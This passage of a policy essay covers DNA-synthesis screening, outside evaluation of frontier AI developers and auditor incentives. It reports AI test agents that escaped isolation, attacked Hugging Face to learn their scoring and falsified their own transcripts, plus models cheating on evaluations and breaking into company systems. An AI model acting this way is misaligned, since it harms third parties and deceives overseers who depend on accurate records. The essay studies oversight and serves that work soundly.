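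Several IGSC members told the researchers afterwards that they had detected the sequences but shipped them anyway, because each order was legal and they couldn't see what other companies were supplying. Better screening software would not have stopped those shipments. The test couldn't show how many of the other sellers had missed the sequences and how many had noticed them and said nothing.

Several weeks later, after the police were supposed to have spoken to the sellers, the researchers placed new orders with eight American companies outside the IGSC. All eight shipped the orders without checking the customer's identity.

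Esvelt also helped develop SecureDNA, so he has an interest in showing that existing arrangements are inadequate. That interest probably didn't affect the result, which depended on whether the sellers shipped the orders. The sample included no Chinese companies, which have an estimated 40% of the market.

The researchers told the sellers privately and waited more than 90 days before publishing. Outside testers of DNA screens have to be more careful than journalists who test image detectors, because criminals could use a list of the sellers that failed to decide where to order. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Joshua Monrad and two colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, set out their goals for 2030. They want more than 80% of sellers to screen orders and customers, and they want published information to leave a would-be attacker unsure which sellers might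 let an order through. The public would then have to judge screening mostly from overall results, and a regulator would see the rest.

### Fixing a flaw before announcing it

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and two different chains can sometimes do the same job. AI software can now design such alternatives, which is useful for making medicines. But screens that look for a resemblance to known sequences may miss them.

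In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington. He, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and David Baker, a pioneer of protein design at the university, used AI to redesign a known toxin on a computer and sent the sequences to four DNA companies to screen. Virtually all the sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to circulate their paper.

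The team kept the details private and worked with the industry on a larger study. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used freely available AI software to redesign a range of dangerous proteins, and thousands of the new versions got past existing screens. They then developed updates for the screening tools with the people who ran them. According to the engineering website GlobalSpec, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that these updates were already in use.

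The change from almost nothing to 97% isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, because the first figure comes from a single toxin and the second covers only the redesigned proteins that the team thought most likely to keep working. Nobody made the proteins, so some of the sequences that the tools caught, and some of the 3% that they missed, might have been harmless.

*Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the team's first technical report. That is a long time to keep quiet about a flaw that anyone with the same free software might have found, but unlike the NSA with EternalBlue, the researchers spent the time getting it repaired. Their job was also much easier than that of Project Glasswing's partners, who needed a separate repair for each of thousands of flaws, because an update to one screening tool protects every seller that uses it.

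The same team later gave four updated tools a harder test. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports that two did well without further changes and the other two improved after another upgrade. It also calls for new methods, because AI design software will keep improving. Integrated DNA Technologies, a large seller that took part in the original study, likewise concluded that the tools need continuous checking.

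Microsoft doesn't sell DNA or depend on fees from companies that do, so it could look for the flaw without worrying that a bad result would hurt sales. It couldn't have fixed the flaw alone, because the sellers and toolmakers controlled the software. This is good evidence for dividing the work, at least when everyone involved wants the same thing. The study couldn't help with sellers that don't screen at all.

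### Why careful sellers lose customers

The IGSC members in the MIT test also said if they held up a legal order while they asked questions, they would lose the customer to a less careful company. Suppose a seller has $10 million in annual sales and a 20% profit margin. Screening costs $100,000 a year, and the delays drive away 2% of its customers, which costs another $40,000 in profit. If every seller had to screen, those customers would have no faster seller to switch to, so the seller would keep the $40,000. Its rivals would face similar screening costs, so it could also raise its prices to recover some of the $100,000.

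Most of the benefit of screening goes to people other than the seller. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British estimate that each £1 spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits. Any such figure depends heavily on a guess about how likely an attack is, but even if the true benefit were ten times as large, the seller would get hardly any of it. Someone who thinks the creator of a risk should pay to detect it can still accept that a seller acting alone is in a difficult position.

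Free tools reduce the cost of screening without solving this problem. France's rules on certain pieces of DNA from dangerous organisms carry criminal penalties. Edison and colleagues report that after these rules became widely known in 2024, many more of the sellers serving French researchers adopted screening tools, though the same companies had earlier turned down free ones. The researchers don't give numbers, and they favour regulation, but the contrast suggests that price was not the main obstacle.

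### What the new American policy requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to use certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the conditions. Suppliers must check their customers, keep records for at least eight years and use a screening tool that NIST has verified. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the tools and the suppliers with mock attacks. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

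The seller still screens orders, but it no longer writes the list of dangerous sequences or grades its own screening. The screening tools must also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. This addresses the most troubling finding of the MIT test, because a seller could no longer detect a dangerous sequence and ship it without the authorities knowing.

The policy has two weaknesses. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", so the outside tester may not have enough money to do the testing. The policy also doesn't cover private buyers, so it gives a seller that serves only those customers no new reason to screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens gets no federal money.

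### Proposed laws in the United States and Europe

S.3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would close that gap. Its sponsors are Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican who introduced it on 29 January 2026, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill would require the Commerce Department to make sellers screen orders and customers. This duty would apply to every company selling to American customers, and audits and mock attacks would test compliance, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Violations could bring civil penalties of up to $750,000 for companies and $500,000 for individuals, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*.

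The bill covers sales to Americans, so it would also apply to foreign companies that sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, think that access to the American market could push foreign companies to screen. A foreign company that never sells to Americans would be unaffected.

Large American sellers support a law requiring screening. Some of their leaders signed an open letter calling for one in June 2026, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support is unsurprising, since they already pay for screening and compete with companies that don't. It also raises the suspicion that they want rules that small rivals can't afford. Franz and colleagues find this unconvincing because the market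 has many competitors and the tools are cheap or free. They are probably right about the software, but a small company would still have to pay people to check customers and prepare for audits.

Despite this support, S.3741 was still in committee in November, as was a related House bill, H.R. 10197, which PolicySoup's *To improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis* dates to 31 August. Both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants their sponsors to combine them into a single law and pass it early in the next Congress.

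The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. According to Zakaria and colleagues, it would make screening compulsory, require sellers to report suspicious transactions and require benchtop machines to include a screen. EU ministers agreed their position on part of the package in June 2026 (Euronews, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*, 2026). But that part deals with genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, according to the Cypriot news agency ΚΥΠΕ, so the agreement didn't bring compulsory screening into force. Britain's 2024 screening guidance covers customers, orders and benchtop machines, but it is voluntary.

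## What outside evaluators of frontier AI can see and find

An outsider who wants to know what an unreleased AI model can do, or has already done inside the company that developed it, depends on that company for the model, the records and often the right to publish. Most of the evidence on outside evaluation therefore comes from cases in which a developer invited the outsider in. By contrast, the MIT researchers who tested DNA sellers placed orders under a false name without needing anyone's permission.

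### How a developer tests its own model

Practice varies, but before a release a developer typically goes through these steps:

1. It decides which dangers to test for and what result would be too dangerous.
2. It collects tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or correcting a faulty laboratory procedure.
3. It prepares a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.
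4. It gives this version tools, instructions and many attempts at each task.
5. It searches the transcripts, which record the model's actions and reasoning, for signs that the model cheated or did badly on purpose.
6. It considers the results alongside its safeguards and decides whether to release the model.

An outsider who has only the finished product can't do the third step and often can't do the fifth. The fourth is possible but expensive.

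If a model can break into a particular network once in every 100 attempts, an evaluator limited to ten attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it happen. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 attempts. A developer can run that many on its own computers, and a patient criminal might manage it too.

The developer also knows what it trained the model on. If the training data included a test's answers, a high score may only show that the model memorized them, and an outsider can't easily tell when this has happened.

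### Three levels of access

| | Customer access | Early access | Deep access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider gets | The released model with its safeguards, and whatever the company publishes | The model before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards or with its full reasoning | Internal records, unreleased models, staff and training details |
| What the outsider can check | Whether public claims hold for the product on sale | Whether the developer's results look right, in time to affect the release | Whether the company's public account matches its private one |
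| What stays hidden | Anything the company keeps private | How the company uses its models internally | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Public information alone can reveal more than one might expect. Anthropic wrote that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, METR (2026) worked out what this might mean for a researcher's total output. One of its economic models is a standard formula called Cobb-Douglas. If coding took a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and AI multiplies the code by c but doesn't help with anything else, then:

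increase in total output = c^β

With half the time spent on coding, the increase is 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Every model that METR tried gave an increase of more than two times. These results all depend on a line of code being as useful as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI writes wordier code. A company's progress also depends on its computing power, so doubling its researchers' output doesn't necessarily make its AI models improve twice as fast.

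In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models that the other already sold. Each had slightly more access than customers get, and each relaxed some safeguards on its own models so that the tests would work. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which avoided many errors but made the models less useful. A rival has the skill that other outside testers often lack and no reason to flatter. But these models were already on sale, so the results couldn't delay a launch. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish findings about it, which may have made both more polite.

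An outsider with early access can also check whether a model is hiding its abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a test of GPT-5 before its release, in which METR used AI to search the model's reasoning. METR concluded that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, though it often cheated. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether anything might make the results misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, but METR had to trust OpenAI on at least some of them.

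Developers can refuse early access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute in September 2026. The institute had tested earlier models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Evaluators who know a company's secrets also become targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and in May probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

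### Reviews of the developers' own reports

An outsider can also review a developer's methods or arguments without testing the model. METR did this for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025. OpenAI couldn't recall the model after release, so before releasing it, the company retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a criminal might achieve. METR and other reviewers made 22 recommendations about these experiments, and OpenAI acted on 11. In October, more than two months after the release, METR published a summary of its advice and OpenAI's response. The reviewers improved the tests, but OpenAI ran them, chose which advice to take and decided to release the model.

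That summer, Anthropic also wrote a trial report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. It judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) draws on both the redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer who has read both can tell the public whether the redacted passages matter, which people who see only the redacted version can't judge. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. It also acknowledged that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

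METR's later reviews of Anthropic were mixed. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

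This kind of review is good at exposing weak arguments but much worse at exposing missing facts, because the reviewer starts from what the developer chose to write down. In the May review, METR did see some private evidence, but it didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the published report.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test in which many tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Three outsiders from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days investigating the attack.

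Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain how much their findings depended on what OpenAI gave them. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, received about 200 more, and told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice.

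On the second visit, the investigators tested whether their set of transcripts was complete. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. With these, they could trace 99 of 100 new messages to an agent in their collection, and they estimated they now had a little over 90% of the message-board activity.

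The extra data changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A report based on the planned two days would have missed the falsification. The investigators also concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them, and less to steal the answers.

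The test for completeness compared the messages with the transcripts, but OpenAI supplied both. A company could have passed it by removing the same agents from both. The investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had done anything like this, and OpenAI's willingness to provide more data is evidence against it.

OpenAI still set the dates that the investigation covered and agreed to its seven questions, one of which it had added. The investigation did not cover the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's systems, or the quality of OpenAI's planned repairs. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

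They also admit worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and say this worry influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but any outsider who hopes for another invitation, however honest, faces the same pressure.

In July, METR had described a fuller investigation that would trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and check whether the developer's repairs would work. According to The Decoder, METR thought this could take weeks or months.

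In October, METR reported that two outsiders had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found several weaknesses.

### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

If AI makes AI research faster, dangerous capabilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders can see how good each released model is, but the evidence of what caused any speed-up is in the developer's records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to examine those causes from outside.

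METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. The work took about 137 working days (the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks), compared with 18 for the three investigators at OpenAI.

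The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose in two periods:

acceleration = yearly gain since October 2025 / yearly gain from March 2024 to October 2025

Anthropic's scores now rise an estimated 1.9 times as fast as they used to, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

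Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because the index underrates Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers tasks with a clear goal, not work such as deciding which research is worth doing. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

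METR also compared Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company added that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR had read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

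Anthropic's sentence was consistent with its own estimate, and its belief that the estimate was too high is a partial defence. But "less than two" is true of both 1.2 and 1.97, and someone reviewing only the public report couldn't have known which was closer to the estimate.

METR and Anthropic disagreed less about danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, so understating how close a model is to it matters even when the model is safe.

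### What METR couldn't publish

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement let METR say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is commercial, but it also concerns safety, because a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research might help rivals do the same and so spread the acceleration that METR was worried about. But the same reason applies to almost any good evidence about fast research, because the more useful the evidence is for judging the speed-up, the more useful it is likely to be to a competitor.

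The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Another expert with the same material might well have settled on 1.4 instead of 2. People are already drawing large conclusions from METR's findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) includes among those findings that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He adds that, on a naive extrapolation, AI could be fully able to improve itself within a year. A sceptic looking for bottlenecks would need the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

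A British parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, though she broadly accepted METR's conclusions. She acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess.

The committee's chair replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). This is a reasonable compromise, because a politician who reads the report in private doesn't help a rival laboratory. Anthropic could reply that committees leak, but White's letter didn't discuss confidential access.

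In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators in the OpenAI case, gives a broader reason for publishing evidence. Cotra argues that people talk too readily about "auditing" AI companies when there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant's signature is useful because other accountants agree on what it means. Until AI evaluators have similar standards, if they publish a verdict without evidence, the public has to trust one group's opinion, and other researchers can't use the verdict to develop better methods.

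Companies redacted much less from other METR reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

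One explanation is that outsiders with deeper access see more that a company wants to hide. Another is that methods for speeding up research are more valuable to competitors than evidence of misbehaviour. A few reports aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, deeper access improves the outsider's knowledge much more than the public's.

### Would the developers have found the problems anyway?

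The developers already knew, or found for themselves, much of what outsiders later told the public. OpenAI was running its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack when it invited the outsiders, and it collected all the data they used. It also gave a public talk about the earlier misbehaviour and the later break-in to its own systems, both of which it had excluded from the outsiders' work. The figure of 1.97 is based on numbers from Anthropic's own private report.

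Anthropic also found problems that outsiders had missed, including the three break-ins by its own models. METR had been reviewing the company's risk reports since 2025 without finding the break-ins. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed that the classifiers for chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap, which it hadn't noticed at the time.

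These are good reasons to keep the developer's own detectors. Few outsiders could search a company's logs as thoroughly as its staff can. But Anthropic had records of the break-ins for months before anyone there recognised them.

The problem with the August report was disclosure. Anthropic's staff had made an estimate of the acceleration that was close to METR's later one, but the company gave the public a vaguer version. An outsider who can compare the internal and public versions is useful even if they find nothing the company didn't already know.

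The outsiders also had little time. In its earlier reviews, METR mostly examined written arguments, which helps explain why it missed events buried in logs. At OpenAI, the investigators understood much more after six days than after two, and might have found more with more time.

We also can't settle the question by counting published findings, because the count leaves out problems that developers find and keep quiet about, as well as those that outsiders find but can't publish. Most of the known cases come from developers that chose to give outsiders access, and those that refuse may have more to hide.

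### What a fair comparison would need

In a fair comparison, an inside team and an outside team would get the same question, the same records and similar amounts of time and computing power. Each team would write down its findings before seeing the other's and give a dated copy to a third party. Otherwise the company could claim afterwards that it had already known what the outside team found, and nobody could check.

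The third party could also plant some problems, such as a false entry in a log or a test that a model had secretly failed, and count how many each team caught. Planted problems have known answers, so they would also reveal false alarms. People who study wildlife have a method for estimating how many real problems both teams missed. If the teams search independently, then:

estimated total = (found by insiders × found by outsiders) / found by both

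Suppose the insiders find 30 problems and the outsiders find 20, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 50. Together the teams have found 38, so about 12 remain. The estimate is too low when some problems are hard for both teams to find, because both then find the same easy ones. The estimate would still be more informative than either list alone.

Outside evaluators would need to choose some of the records themselves. If the company selects them all, the test measures how well the evaluators analyse what they receive, but not whether they would notice something missing. The comparison should also include companies that didn't volunteer, which would probably require a law.

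Expertise matters as well as access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made this point when Anthropic let in METR's team, and that she also wanted tests that other people could repeat. If outsiders did badly, the organisers would have to find out whether they lacked skill, time or familiarity with the company's systems. They could repeat the comparison with a second outside team that had already spent several months in the company.

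When evidence is too confidential to publish, a second group of evaluators could read it and make its own estimate before seeing the first. For Anthropic's research speed, a second estimate near two would make METR's conclusion much more credible without giving rivals any new details, while an estimate of 1.2 would show that the answer depended heavily on who read the evidence.

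## Who pays the outsider?

The company being examined usually pays the outside evaluator. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who reports too many problems, so the auditor has a reason to report fewer. The public may then trust a biased report more than it would have trusted the company's own. A field experiment with factories in India measured how biased such audits can be and tested a way to fix them.

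### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, made heavily polluting factories submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory in the experiment normally hired a private firm, which had to visit three times a year, take readings and report them to the state regulator. The rules barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit that should have cost around $800, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the readings.

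Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 factories in two regions that had to hire such firms and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
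- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of the auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other 240 factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, whose auditors had no warning that anyone might check.

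| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings that were just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of dust readings exceeded the limit, while the engineers put the figure at 59%. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives and didn't require finding more honest auditors.

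About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.4 standard deviations, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

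Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far over the limit, so those slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report. The same could happen under a law like the FRONTIER Act, whose strongest power applies only in an emergency.

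### Why the auditors became more honest

An auditor who cares only about money will file a false report when:

gain from pleasing the client > chance of detection × loss if detected

Random assignment and the common fund reduced what an auditor could gain from leniency, because a factory could no longer reward it with more work. The repeat readings made false reports more likely to be detected. If an auditor invents readings at ten factories and each has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, there is an 89% chance that the engineers will return to at least one. The higher fee and the accuracy bonus gave the auditor more to lose.

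The researchers tested these changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the bonus helped. Under the new rules, the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, though something else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the new system depend on each other. If a common fund pays the auditors but factories still choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Higher pay on its own gives a dishonest auditor more money for the same false report. They also warn that two years is a short time and that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits, though these figures depend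 on strong assumptions.

### Credit ratings and antivirus tests

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower, or issuer, often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest this affects the ratings. One examined a single agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are investments made from bundles of debts. The staff who monitored these investments judged them more accurately than the business-oriented staff who rated them, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

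This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it fits the same pattern. In 2008, New York's attorney general partly remedied the problem by getting the rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings up front. An issuer could no longer refuse to pay after seeing a disappointing rating, though it could still go to a different agency next time.

A company can also mislead an outsider by controlling what the outsider tests. In 2015 three leading antivirus testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and Virus Bulletin, found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had submitted software with a rival's detection engine, Bitdefender, switched on and its own switched off. Customers got the opposite settings by default, which would give them much less protection and probably more false alarms. The laboratories withdrew Qihoo's certifications for that year, according to The Register's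 *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015).

Qihoo denied giving the laboratories a different version and withdrew from their tests (South China Morning Post, *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*). Soon afterwards, a second Chinese company, Tencent, faced similar accusations (Softpedia, *Security Vendor Tencent Optimizes Antivirus for Better Independent Test Results*).

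Downloading the software instead of accepting a copy from the company might not have been enough. Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes the laboratories' statement that the test version was also on seemingly public parts of Qihoo's websites. A tester has to get the product the way ordinary customers do. Nobody can do this with an unreleased AI model, so its evaluator would have to check after the launch that the model on sale is the one it tested. Money can still matter in such cases, because a laboratory that charges for its tests may lose a client by exposing that client.

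### When AI developers choose their verifiers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay also published by the legal research institute LawAI, objects that under the leading plans for licensed verifiers, including the FRONTIER Act, an AI developer would typically select and pay the organisation that certifies it. Connecticut's pilot allows the state to approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer in court. The developer would therefore benefit from a favourable verdict and have several verifiers to choose from. The yearly audits that Illinois requires have the same weakness.

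Supporters of licensed verifiers expect competition to improve the verifiers' methods, but that depends on what the customers want. In Gujarat, auditors competed on price for customers who wanted a favourable report, and the price fell below the cost of an honest audit. The threat of losing a licence didn't prevent this, because hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. A licensing system for AI would need someone to check the verifiers' work, as the engineers did on their return visits.

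Several proposals would keep an evaluator's pay from depending on its verdict. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes that developers pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum. No developer would then pay its own evaluator directly, but if the Forum, which is the developers' industry body, also chose the evaluators, they would still have a reason to please the industry. Hassabis's industry-funded standards body would carry the same risk.

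The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and arrange their funding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, selecting the verifiers and paying them as separate tasks. The distinction is useful because a common fund would have done little in Gujarat if the factories had still chosen the auditors.

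The Gujarat system for auditing factory pollution is harder to copy in frontier AI. There are only a few leading developers and few evaluators skilled enough to test their models, so a random draw would have few names in it. A new evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this takes a lot of effort, as in financial auditing, it may be better to assign an auditor for more than a year.

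A model evaluation is also harder to replicate than a chimney measurement, because two good evaluators can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. Paying evaluators to agree with each other could make them hide their doubts. A bonus for accuracy would be safer for narrow questions with repeatable answers, such as how often a model completes a fixed set of hacking tasks.

### Would insurers do it better?

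The LawAI essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. If a model caused harm, its developer's insurer would have to pay the victims. The insurer would want an accurate assessment of the danger, because it would lose money if it underestimated the danger and lose customers to a cheaper rival if it exaggerated it. It could also charge less to developers that took more care.

LawAI gives another argument using fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects the neighbours as well as its owner, so the owner gets only part of the benefit and spends too little on fire safety. A company that insures most of the street gains from protecting all of it. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research that would help them all, even if none of them would pay for it alone.

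The main objection is that insurers set prices using past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. Suppose ten developers have each operated for five years without one. Even if each had a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be about a 5% chance of this record. We would also expect the same record if the yearly risk were one in a million. For a policy that pays out $10 billion, the expected yearly loss could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $600 million. To be equally confident that the yearly risk was below 0.1%, an insurer would need about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe.

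Insurers are already wary of more ordinary AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked the authorities to let them limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer described the technology as too much of a "black box". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then, insurers had no good ways to verify their customers' security.

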